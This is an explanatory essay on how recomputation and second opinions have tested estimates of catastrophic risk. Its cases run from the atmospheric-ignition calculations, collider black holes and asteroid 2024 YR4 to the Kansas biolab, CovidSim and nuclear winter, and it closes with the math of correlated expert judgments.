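### Was there ever a three-in-a-million estimate?

The figure of three in a million, which many retellings give as the physicists' estimate of the risk, was Compton's threshold for action. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with Compton. In the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". Buck wrote that the calculated risk was slightly less, but she did not give the number. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

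Bethe rejected the whole story, writing in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Buck's article is also suspect because, according to Nautilus, many of its quotations from Compton repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

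Bethe is still the better witness because he did one of the calculations himself, although he was defending his own work decades later and had called the reaction "incredibly unlikely" as well as impossible. The method also makes Buck's figure doubtful, because an energy balance produces a ratio of losses to gains and has no step that turns a ratio of 1.6, or of 1,000, into a probability. Hamming remembered checking a probability, but his account gives no number. A meaningful probability would have to include the chance that the physicists were wrong, and LA-602 contains no such estimate.

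### Objections from outsiders

In March 1946, before LA-602 existed, the United States was preparing nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll that would include an underwater explosion. Percy Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize that year for work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that the bomb might start a fusion reaction in the water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but argued that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what might happen far into new territory. To an outsider, he wrote, the case for "running even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. He feared the explosion itself less than the public reaction if people learned that the safety argument was flimsy. He thought that reaction might lead to the suppression of science.

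Bridgman's objection, like the worry that any argument might be flawed, applies to almost any new experiment, so it can't show which ones to stop. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, but it is unclear whether it changed anything.

Wiescher and Langanke explain that hydrogen bombs could release up to a thousand times as much energy as the first fission bombs, and that underwater tests raised further concerns because water is denser than air and contains more hydrogen. Scientists also considered whether oxygen nuclei in the ocean might fuse. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, without igniting the atmosphere or the ocean.

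Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist at the University of Illinois Medical Center, reopened the question in 1975 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He cited three in a million as the wartime estimate and called for someone to rerun the calculations on a modern computer. The response was scornful. Bethe published a rebuttal, and Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote to the Department of Energy that he would not try to clear up Dudley's confusion about matters including "aether energy". Inside Science also quotes Batzel's conclusion that "extremely conservative calculations" had shown a chain reaction in the air or sea to be completely impossible.

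Dudley's physics was poor, but his request for a recomputation was reasonable, and it seems to have led to one. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore published a study of the conditions under which a nuclear detonation could spread through an atmosphere or an ocean. They found that neither the Earth's air nor its oceans could sustain such a detonation under any circumstances. They calculated that an ocean with 20 times as much deuterium as the real one could burn if a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off. That is 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded.

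This result is more useful than another statement that ignition is impossible, because readers can see from it how wrong the physics would have to be before there was any danger. The check was only partly independent. Weaver and Wood used a new, more general analysis, but they worked at a weapons laboratory and Wood was a protégé of Teller. However, they published in an open journal, so physicists with no connection to the laboratories could examine their work.

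The wartime physicists concentrated on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and overlooked another effect on the air. Wiescher explains in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024) that neutrons from the explosions turned atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, which is now spread through living things. This did not threaten humanity, but it involved the same nitrogen the physicists were worried about.

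### Castle Bravo

Bomb designers made a much larger mistake in predicting the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that the United States conducted at Bikini on March 1, 1954, using a new kind of fuel. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Ord and colleagues give 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

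According to the usual explanation, the designers had left a reaction out of their model. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it splits into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. The designers supposedly neglected lithium-7, but a fast neutron can break that up too:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

The reaction produces helium, tritium and a slower neutron that can make more tritium from lithium-6. Ord and colleagues rely on this explanation when they present Castle Bravo as a modeling error, though they describe the reaction as a decay of lithium-7, which is a stable isotope.

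The explanation is false, according to Bates and Chadwick (2024) in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. The reaction is real, and physicists did know little about it at the time. A paper published on the day of the test estimated the cross section, a measure of how readily a reaction occurs, at 50 millibarns for one part of the process. By July a Los Alamos report put the whole process at 325 millibarns, close to the modern value of 302. But modern Los Alamos computer codes show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Bates and Chadwick asked colleagues at Livermore to check this independently, and Livermore's own codes gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers made some other mistake, perhaps in the equations describing how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but they think the real reason may never be known.

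Outsiders can't repeat the new calculations because the weapons codes are secret. Still, calculations from two laboratories with separate codes are better evidence than the old explanation of the failed forecast, which people had accepted for about 70 years without recomputing it. Bates and Chadwick found that explanation repeated in both popular books and internal Los Alamos documents.

Castle Bravo still shows that experts can be wrong by a factor of about two in a field they know well, even if nobody can say where the error lay. An error that large could have erased the smallest safety factor in LA-602. It would not have made ignition possible, because that safety factor applies only at about 116 billion degrees, and Wiescher and Langanke report that nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million.

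### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders raised a harder problem, since physicists build them to explore conditions where their theories may fail. Critics have worried about three kinds of disaster. A collision might shift empty space into a lower energy state, creating a bubble that expanded at the speed of light and destroyed everything in its path. It might produce a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange matter" that could convert the ordinary matter it touched into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Or it might create a black hole that consumed the planet.

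The main reply to all three is that cosmic rays have long caused such collisions in nature without harm. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this cosmic-ray argument in 1983, against the danger to empty space. Its main strength is that it doesn't depend on a correct theory of what the collisions produce.

The argument from cosmic rays striking the Moon has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates flies off at high speed and may pass through the Moon without reacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave something moving slowly enough to react. In 1999 Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz tried to close this gap for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), then under construction at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields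 in the galaxy would slow any strangelets from these collisions, and some would end up inside newly forming stars. If the strangelets were dangerous, they would destroy stars, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. The three physicists concluded from the observed supernova rate that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

This is an upper limit, not an estimate. Taken at face value, it allows for up to 13 expected deaths a year among 6.5 billion people. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument, any of which could be mistaken. They also report that in 2004 Adrian Kent found errors in the probabilities stated in versions of the paper and in Brookhaven's own safety report. These may have been only typesetting errors, but they affected the numbers readers would use to judge the risk.

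Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a more serious flaw in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. The safety case had counted the Earth's survival as evidence, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been left to record it. They instead looked at when the Earth formed. If planets rarely lasted long, most observers should live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but the Earth formed fairly late. Combining this with earlier work on collisions, they put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion per year.

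The original argument was flawed, but the repaired version set a stricter upper limit on the risk than Dar and his co-authors had. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that the danger was greater than people thought. The flaw also mattered more for some disasters than for others. A bubble of altered space would arrive at the speed of light, without warning, so nobody could have seen one. If a strangelet destroyed a distant star, however, observers on Earth would survive to see it, so the absence of such events from the records is evidence against that risk. Ord and colleagues point out that the repaired argument has weaknesses too, because it depends on a complex model of planet formation and on disputed reasoning about what observers should expect to see.

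### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

By the time CERN was preparing its much more powerful Large Hadron Collider, most of the concern was about black holes. Ord and colleagues found that the theoretical papers did not treat them as a hazard, because they all assumed that tiny black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. Nobody had observed this radiation, and a 2001 paper had proposed using colliders to test whether it exists. Critics reasonably asked whether an experiment's safety should depend on a theory that the experiment might test.

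Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 with an argument in three layers, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

| Layer | Argument | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaporation | Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay quickly | Quantum theory and gravity |
| 2. Electric charge | A stable black hole made by a cosmic ray would stop inside the Earth if it kept its charge, so the Earth's survival rules out charged ones. To be dangerous, a black hole would have to lose its charge but not evaporate, which is probably inconsistent | The link between losing charge and evaporating, and the Earth's survival |
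| 3. Growth | A stable, neutral black hole would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth, or grow so fast that cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars | Models of how black holes absorb matter, and the observed ages of dense stars |

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever from such black holes".

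Ord and colleagues praised this approach but argued that the safety report should not settle the question. They calculated that if 1,000 expected deaths were acceptable and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw could be no higher than 0.15 percent. They considered the 1 in 10,000 figure generous because experts had missed the flaw in the safety case for RHIC. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the limit would be 0.015 percent. They wanted a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics to work on these numbers, and on how to value future generations, before the collider went ahead on the basis of the report.

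Physicists can reply that their argument has three layers, so a single figure for the chance of a flaw misrepresents it. A mistake about Hawking radiation wouldn't change the ages of white dwarfs, which astronomers measure without any theory of how black holes evaporate. The survivorship problem doesn't affect this evidence either, because losing a distant star would not have removed the people observing it. If each layer had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail only 1 time in a million. The chance of disaster if all three failed could then be as high as 15 percent without exceeding the same limit of 1,000 expected deaths.

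The strength of this reply depends on whether the failures are independent. The same two physicists wrote all three layers, and a mistaken assumption about gravity could affect more than one of them. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single mistake that defeated all three, the limit would be back at about 0.15 percent. But even if the whole argument failed, disaster would probably still be unlikely. The collider would have to be able to make black holes, which requires gravity to be far stronger at tiny distances than standard theory implies, and those black holes would have to be stable, slow enough to stay in the Earth, and quick to grow. A figure below 0.15 percent therefore seems defensible for black holes, but it is harder to defend for a danger nobody has thought of, where the main evidence of safety is the cosmic-ray argument.

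## What did recomputation change for asteroids, laboratory leaks, epidemics and nuclear winter?

Astronomers who forecast asteroid impacts have an advantage that the bomb and collider physicists lacked. New observations usually arrive within weeks, and anyone with the data and suitable software can recompute an orbit. In early 1998, however, only one office had the newest data.

### The asteroid scare of March 1998

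On March 11, 1998, Brian Marsden announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, was "virtually certain" to pass closer than the Moon in October 2028. Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world. In a press sheet, he added that there was a small chance of a collision. *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* (Chapman, 1998) explains that an asteroid of that size could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. The story made headlines worldwide.

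Marsden had not checked the result with colleagues at other institutions. They could not have recomputed it from all the data, because he kept incoming observations for a month before sharing them. Within hours of the announcement, colleagues persuaded him to release the newest observations. A few hours later, Paul Chodas and Don Yeomans at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and Karri Muinonen in Helsinki had each found that the chance of an impact was essentially zero. According to Chapman, Marsden refused to issue a correction that evening and was still telling reporters at noon the next day that the asteroid could hit. He withdrew the warning late on March 12.

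Marsden gave new data as his reason. That day, astronomers had found the asteroid on photographs taken in 1990, which moved the predicted miss to 980,000 kilometers. But Chodas and Yeomans explain in *Could Asteroid 1997 XF11 Collide with Earth?* (1998) that the photographs were not needed to rule out a collision. The 88 days of observations available on March 11 placed the asteroid's 2028 position somewhere within an ellipse more than 1,000 times longer than it was wide. The ellipse's length made the miss distance hard to predict, but because it was so narrow, the asteroid was unlikely to come closer than about 28,000 kilometers, compared with the Earth's radius of about 6,400 kilometers. JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998), issued on March 12, also states that the two had calculated a zero probability of impact before anyone found the photographs.

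Marsden's policy was only part of the problem. Chapman points out that the data that were public by late December 1997 already ruled out an impact for all practical purposes, but nobody had done the calculation.

In a talk published as *1997 XF11*, Marsden (1999) replied that the announcement had prompted the search that turned up the photographs. He also argued that the critics had looked at the wrong year. A close pass in 2028 could have changed the asteroid's orbit and brought it back in 2037 or 2040, when its path and the Earth's would nearly cross. He roughly estimated that risk by dividing the Earth's diameter by the length of the Earth's orbit, which gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, and allowing for the asteroid to return at most once every 1.53 years. The result is close to 1 in 100,000. The 1990 photographs ruled out these later impacts too. Marsden's estimate doesn't support his statement about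 2028, but it shows that a recomputation can refute a published claim and leave a related danger unexamined.

The International Astronomical Union later offered to review predictions of serious impacts before publication. In the version it described (International Astronomical Union, 2001), anyone making such a prediction could send the data and computational details to five specialists, including Chodas, Yeomans and Muinonen, who would usually reply within 72 hours. The review was voluntary and confidential, and authors remained free to publish regardless of the reviewers' conclusions.

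### Three orbit systems and a one percent threshold

Three centers now routinely compute impact probabilities. NASA's JPL runs Sentry, the European Space Agency (ESA) runs Aegis, and a group in Italy runs NEODyS. Each works out which orbits fit the observations and what share of them lead to an impact. One method is to simulate many virtual asteroids on slightly different orbits that all fit the data. If 2 of 100,000 hit the Earth, the probability is 1 in 50,000. The centers use their own methods and software, so comparing their results is at least a level 3 check, but they all depend on the same telescopes' measurements.

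Most of these probabilities are tiny. ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) counts 42,832 known near-Earth asteroids and 2,195 objects with some chance of hitting the Earth. None of the objects added in October reached a noticeably high rating.

Two international bodies have agreed on when a probability should lead to action. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observers and orbit specialists, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) links space agencies. Their thresholds appear in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* (2017):

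| Action | Probability of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments and the public | Above 1% | Above 10 meters | No limit |
| Begin emergency planning on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 meters | Within 20 years |
| Begin planning space missions | Above 1% | Above 50 meters | Within 50 years |

SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) describes the 1 percent threshold as "a compromise between not being overly alarmist and not warning too late". Space missions have a lower threshold than emergency planning on the ground, which makes sense because a spacecraft takes years to build and fly. The thresholds apply only after specialists have verified the data and analysis.

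### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The first real test of this system began on December 27, 2024, when a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 meters across. It could have devastated a city or a region but did not threaten humanity. The three centers soon put the chance of an impact on December 22, 2032, at about 0.05 percent, and their results were within 20 percent of each other.

By January 21, the three centers' estimates of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth had diverged. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025) gives NASA's estimate as 0.5 percent, ESA's as 0.99 percent and NEODyS's as 0.89 percent. The specialists met on January 22 and 23 to find out why. The slides *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) describe how they compared the weight each center gave to different observations,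 the outliers it rejected and its treatment of timing errors. They accepted that small differences would remain but agreed that all three centers should cross 1 percent at the same time, which they did on January 27. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notified the United Nations, the first time it had done so outside an exercise.

The agreement to cross together probably prevented a confusing public dispute, but it also made the joint crossing weaker evidence than three results from groups that had not conferred. Each center kept its own method, so their estimates still differed after the meetings. On February 18, when the probability peaked, NASA put it at 3.1 percent, ESA at 2.8 percent and NEODyS at 2.3 percent.

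The impact probability then fell within days. It was well below 1 percent by February 20, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004 percent on February 24, 59 days after discovery, with no significant chance of an impact for the next century. Unlike in 1998, the change came from new observations, since no center had made a mistake for the others to correct. The recomputations gave people a reason to trust the estimate while it was still changing.

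### Why a probability can rise before it falls to zero

The asteroid's possible positions at closest approach might lie along a line 1.27 million kilometers long, each equally likely. If the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometers wide, is on that line, it covers 1 percent of it, so the probability of impact is 1 percent. If better observations halve the line and the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 2 percent, and another halving makes it 4 percent. The probability rises because the Earth takes up a larger share of the asteroid's possible positions, even though the asteroid's true position has not changed. Once the line shrinks enough to exclude the Earth, the probability drops to zero. If the asteroid were going to hit, the probability would keep climbing to 100 percent.

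ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) calls this a well understood pattern. A series of increases is not a reason to expect another. Suppose the probability is 2 percent and the next observation will remove half of the line. The Earth is equally likely to be on either half, so the probability has a 50 percent chance of rising to 4 percent and a 50 percent chance of falling to zero, which still averages 2 percent. If analysts expected a higher average, they should already have raised their estimate.

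The same reasoning limits how often a well-calibrated probability can climb high. An asteroid with a 1 percent probability of impact has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 percent, because otherwise the average of its future values would exceed 1 percent. Farnocchia prepared officials for a possible rise by simulating how the probability for 2024 YR4 might change. On February 4 he told them that it would probably fall below 0.1 percent but could exceed 20 percent in the worst case.

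The 3.1 percent estimate should also not be counted as a failed forecast. Objects of this size hit the Earth about once in 5,000 years, so Farnocchia calculated that a 1 percent warning about one of them should occur roughly once in 50 years. If the probabilities are accurate, about 99 in 100 such warnings will end without an impact, and setting the threshold at 1 percent means accepting that many false alarms.

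### What the asteroid agencies did while they waited

The astronomers mostly used the time to observe. At least 63 telescopes and other instruments supplied more than 500 observations. The asteroid appeared to meet the threshold for formal mission planning, but NASA and SMPAG treated the threshold as guidance and put planning off. They reasoned that it could begin in late April or May, when the asteroid would be too faint for ground-based telescopes and they would have most of the data.

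Even with almost eight years left, a few months of planning would have mattered, because there was less room for delay than it seemed. If the probability had stayed above 1 percent, the next good chance to observe the asteroid would have come in 2028. NASA engineers later calculated that a reconnaissance spacecraft could in theory have launched in December 2025 and reached the asteroid in February 2027. Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said that current technology did not allow a mission to be ready so quickly.

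Radar was the best check because it measures an asteroid's distance directly, but it was no longer possible by the time astronomers knew they needed it. The one suitable radar still working, at Goldstone in California, could have observed 2024 YR4 only until about December 29, around the time NASA confirmed that the asteroid deserved special attention. Lance Benner, a radar astronomer, told Borzych that the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have ruled out an impact early on. NASA and ESA have since been testing faster alerts.

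The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon rose to 4.3 percent after an Earth impact had been ruled out. James Webb Space Telescope observations in February 2026 ruled out a lunar impact too, with the asteroid predicted to miss the Moon by more than 20,000 kilometers.

### The animal disease laboratory in Kansas

Asteroid forecasters can add observations until the answer is clear, but a forecast about an unbuilt laboratory depends partly on assumptions about how people will behave in it and how closely builders will follow the design. In 2008 the US Department of Homeland Security chose Manhattan, Kansas, as the site of the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility, a laboratory for studying dangerous animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads rapidly among cattle and pigs. An outbreak would not be an existential risk, but the two official assessments of its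 probability differ so widely that they are a good test of how far such estimates can be trusted.

Congress withheld construction money until the department had assessed the risk at the site and the National Research Council, then the research arm of the National Academies, had reviewed the assessment. The Council's committee completed its review, *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment*, in 2010 and reported "several major shortcomings" in the department's work. The committee calculated that the department's own estimates implied a probability approaching 70 percent that virus from the laboratory would infect animals outside at some time in 50 years. The National Academies put the economic damage at $9 billion to $50 billion on the same estimates, and the committee thought both the risk and the cost could well be significantly higher.

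The department then produced an updated assessment, using plans that were 65 percent complete. It covered 142 ways in which the virus could escape, including tornadoes and earthquakes, and put their combined probability at 0.11 percent over 50 years. The two figures are easier to compare as yearly rates:

| Assessment | Probability over 50 years | Approximate yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 70% | 1 in 42 |
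| 2012 | 0.11% | 1 in 46,000 |

The estimated yearly risk had fallen by a factor of about 1,100. Part of the drop may be real, since the building's design had improved. But the department had also changed its model and assumptions, so the two totals alone are not enough to determine how much safer the building had become.

The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) presents a second committee's review of the update. The committee called the update a "substantial improvement", according to Infection Control Today's *DHS Issues Report on Risks of Proposed Kansas Biocontainment Lab* (2012), but concluded that it still characterized the risks inadequately. KCUR's *Report Slams NBAF Risk Assessment* (2012) quotes the verdict "Not trustworthy". The committee considered the assumed rates of human error too optimistic and objected to how the assessment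 handled failures that depend on one another.

Neither committee produced a better number. Both mainly read the assessment, a level 1 check, although the first also did some arithmetic on the department's estimates. This showed that the 0.11 percent figure lacked support, but not whether the true value was 0.2 percent or 20 percent.

The formula for argument failure gives a rough estimate of the remaining risk. If there is a 1 percent chance that the updated assessment's figure of 0.11 percent is badly flawed, and the risk in that case is the original 70 percent, the total is 0.99 × 0.11 + 0.01 × 70, or about 0.8 percent. If the chance of a flaw is 10 percent, the total is about 7 percent. The second committee's criticisms make 10 percent easier to defend than 1 percent, though 70 percent is a pessimistic assumption for a building whose design had improved.

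The delay did little harm because the old laboratory on Plum Island, off Long Island, was still operating. The government eventually built the Kansas facility and held its opening ceremony in May 2023. The reviews had allowed time for a safer design, but construction went ahead without an agreed probability of a leak.

### Imperial College's Report 9

During an epidemic, there may not be time even for a review. On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published Report 9. Their computer model, later named CovidSim, simulated how individuals infect each other at home, school, work and elsewhere. It projected up to half a million deaths in the United Kingdom if the government did nothing to slow the spread of COVID-19. The country went into lockdown a week later, and many people cited the report as one of the main reasons, according to the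 University of Cambridge.

The code was not public at the time. When Imperial released a version some weeks later, programmers criticized its quality, and some commentators concluded that the forecast was worthless. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then reran the simulations on the university's high-performance computer. About 11 weeks after the forecast, he certified that he could reproduce the results, according to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*.

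The new numbers were close but not identical to the originals. The model uses random numbers, and the rerun averaged ten simulations. Imperial had also replaced a proprietary population map with an open one and changed part of the program to give the same output every time.

Eglen's level 2 check established that this program with these inputs produces these numbers. He did not review the epidemiology. Validating a model means checking whether its predictions match the world, preferably using data that nobody used to build or adjust it. A program can pass Eglen's check and still fail validation. If modelers entered a death rate twice as high as the real one, everyone who reran the program would get the same inflated number of deaths. Conversely, messy code that is hard to rerun may still describe an epidemic well.

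Researchers at the University of Edinburgh reproduced the March predictions with the released code and then compared the model with what happened. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* concludes that the model would have given a good forecast if Imperial had assumed a higher R0, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. Imperial's main scenario used 2.4, and the Edinburgh team thought about 3.5 would have fitted better. The difference matters most at the start of an epidemic. One case leads to about 80 new cases in the fifth round of infection, about a month later, if R0 is 2.4, and to about 525 if it is 3.5.

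On this point the original forecast was too optimistic, because the virus spread faster than the team had assumed. The Edinburgh researchers also found that, without a vaccination program, none of the strategies for merely slowing the epidemic would have kept predicted deaths below 200,000, according to Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*. But they chose the better R0 after seeing the data, and fitting a model to known data is an easier test than predicting correctly in advance. Nobody can test the forecast of half a million deaths, because the government did not let the epidemic run unchecked.

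In 2021 Wouter Edeling, Hamid Arabnejad and colleagues published a study of how sensitive CovidSim was to its 940 inputs. They found that 19 affected the results most, and that the model could amplify uncertainty in those inputs by up to 300 percent. When they varied the inputs over plausible ranges, the model matched observed deaths poorly, and they warned that there was further uncertainty about the model's structure. Their analysis did not contradict Eglen's certificate, because he had tested only whether one set of inputs gave the published output. For a government deciding how much to trust a forecast, the sensitivity analysis is more useful than Eglen's check, and a rough version of it could have accompanied Report 9.

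The government still had good reason not to wait for either check. Report 9 projected that daily deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic would peak after about three months, so the certificate would have arrived not long before the peak. Report 9 was also one of several pieces of modeling that ministers had received. A rough comparison of different models in March was more useful than an exact reproduction of one of them in June. Publishing the code with the forecast would have let outsiders start checking it at once, without delaying anything.

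### Nuclear winter after 1983

After more than 40 years, researchers who have checked the nuclear winter forecast still disagree about whether it is right. Sagan's one-dimensional model gave a cooling of about 40°C, but it left out the oceans, which hold heat that winds can carry over land. By 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had used three-dimensional models to argue that the cooling would be considerably milder, more like autumn than winter.

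Later models made the danger look serious again, this time because sunlight heated the soot and it rose into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues put 150 million tonnes of soot from a war between the United States and Russia into a modern climate model. The global average temperature fell by 7 to 8°C and was still about 4°C below normal ten years later. In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated the scenario with a newer model. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* describes their work as a replay of the 1983 study with updated threats and climate models. The 2007 and 2019 models differed in resolution and in how they treated the soot particles, but they produced similar cooling.

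That is a level 4 check, but it covers only the last part of the argument. Both teams started their simulations with 150 million tonnes of soot already high in the atmosphere. If the fires would not put that much soot there, the matching results describe a scenario that would not happen.

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos examined the earlier steps by simulating the fires as well as the climate for a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. Robock's group had assumed that about 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. With the same amount of soot at a similar height, the Los Alamos climate model gave results similar to those of the earlier studies. But the team's own simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes. They found no nuclear winter, because the vast majority of that soot stayed below 12 kilometers, where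 weather removes it quickly.

Robock and others objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated a district with far less to burn than a dense South Asian city. In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory found that the effect on the climate depended heavily on how much fuel there was to burn. In their simulations, smoke from weak fires stayed low and had little effect, while intense fires sent enough smoke high into the atmosphere to block sunlight for about four years, a shorter time than earlier studies had predicted.

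Schiff cites satellite observations from 2017 in which sunlight lifted smoke from Canadian forest fires well into the stratosphere. They confirm that sunlight can raise soot once the soot is high enough, but not that a burning city would send most of its soot to that height.

The forecast is therefore a chain in which some links have had good checks and others have not:

| Step | Do the studies agree? |
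|---|---|
| Number of weapons and their targets | Each study chooses a scenario, so there is no single answer to check |
| Amount of fuel that burns | No, and the result depends heavily on it |
| Amount of soot the fires produce | Partly. In the India–Pakistan case, the figures were 3.7 and 5 million tonnes |
| Height the soot reaches | No. This is the main reason the Los Alamos result is so different |
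| How long soot stays in the stratosphere | Broadly. It remains for years, though newer models remove it faster |
| Cooling caused by a given amount of high soot | Largely yes, across several climate models |

Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Congress asked for an independent assessment in 2021. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, published in June 2025, considers four scenarios, from a single detonation to a large exchange, and follows each step from the fires to the effects on society. It identifies major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage and doesn't declare either side right. It recommends that US agencies support model intercomparison projects, in which several groups run the same cases and compare their results. If groups did this separately for fuel, smoke height and climate, they could find out which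 step caused a disagreement about the final temperature.

The committee's members also wanted researchers to spend less effort on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That advice is sensible for military planners but suits the study of existential risk less well, because the danger to humanity as a whole comes almost entirely from the extreme cases. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees both Los Alamos and Livermore, paid for the study. Its funding does not discredit the findings, but is a reason to want another review with a different sponsor.

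In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, its first broad study of the subject since 1988. UNA-UK reports that 144 countries voted in favor, while the United Kingdom, France and Russia voted against. The panel has 21 members and seven working groups, and its report is due in 2027. Its deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, a survivor of the Nagasaki bomb, told reporters that he hoped science would show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", as quoted in The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. No climate model has shown that, and a panel member who expects that result is poorly placed to test it.

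No government ever openly based a decision on the nuclear winter forecast. The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended. If the higher soot estimates are right, the remaining weapons are more than enough to cause a nuclear winter.

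## How much does a second opinion add when experts share data and assumptions?

A second opinion adds most when the person giving it is unlikely to repeat the first person's mistake. Two teams using climate models agreed about nuclear winter, but both had assumed the same amount of soot. A third team that copied the assumption would repeat any mistake in it.

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved that, under ideal conditions, a majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. The members vote on a question with two possible answers, each has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the votes are independent, so one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. If three experts are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432,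 so the majority is right about 65 percent of the time. This rises to 75 percent with 11 such experts and 98 percent with 101.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that each expert is right more than half the time and that experts judge independently. Neither assumption is safe for forecasts of catastrophe. If each expert is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 independent experts is right about 2 percent of the time, and nobody has a track record on human extinction that would show whether experts are right more than half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe independence as "notoriously violated". Suppose all 101 experts rely on one set of measurements, which misleads everyone one time in five. The majority can then be right at most 80 percent of the time, however many experts join. Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's conclusion with a more modest one, that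 large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

### What ten opinions are worth

Forecasters usually give a number instead of a vote. Suppose n experts make equally good estimates, each with an error of variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation r. The average of their estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the n experts are worth:

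m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This result goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, in which Clemen and Winkler (1985) called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Ten experts with a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. As the number of experts grows, the equivalent number of independent experts approaches 1/r, so no number of experts with a correlation of 0.5 is worth more than two independent ones.

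| Correlation of errors | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

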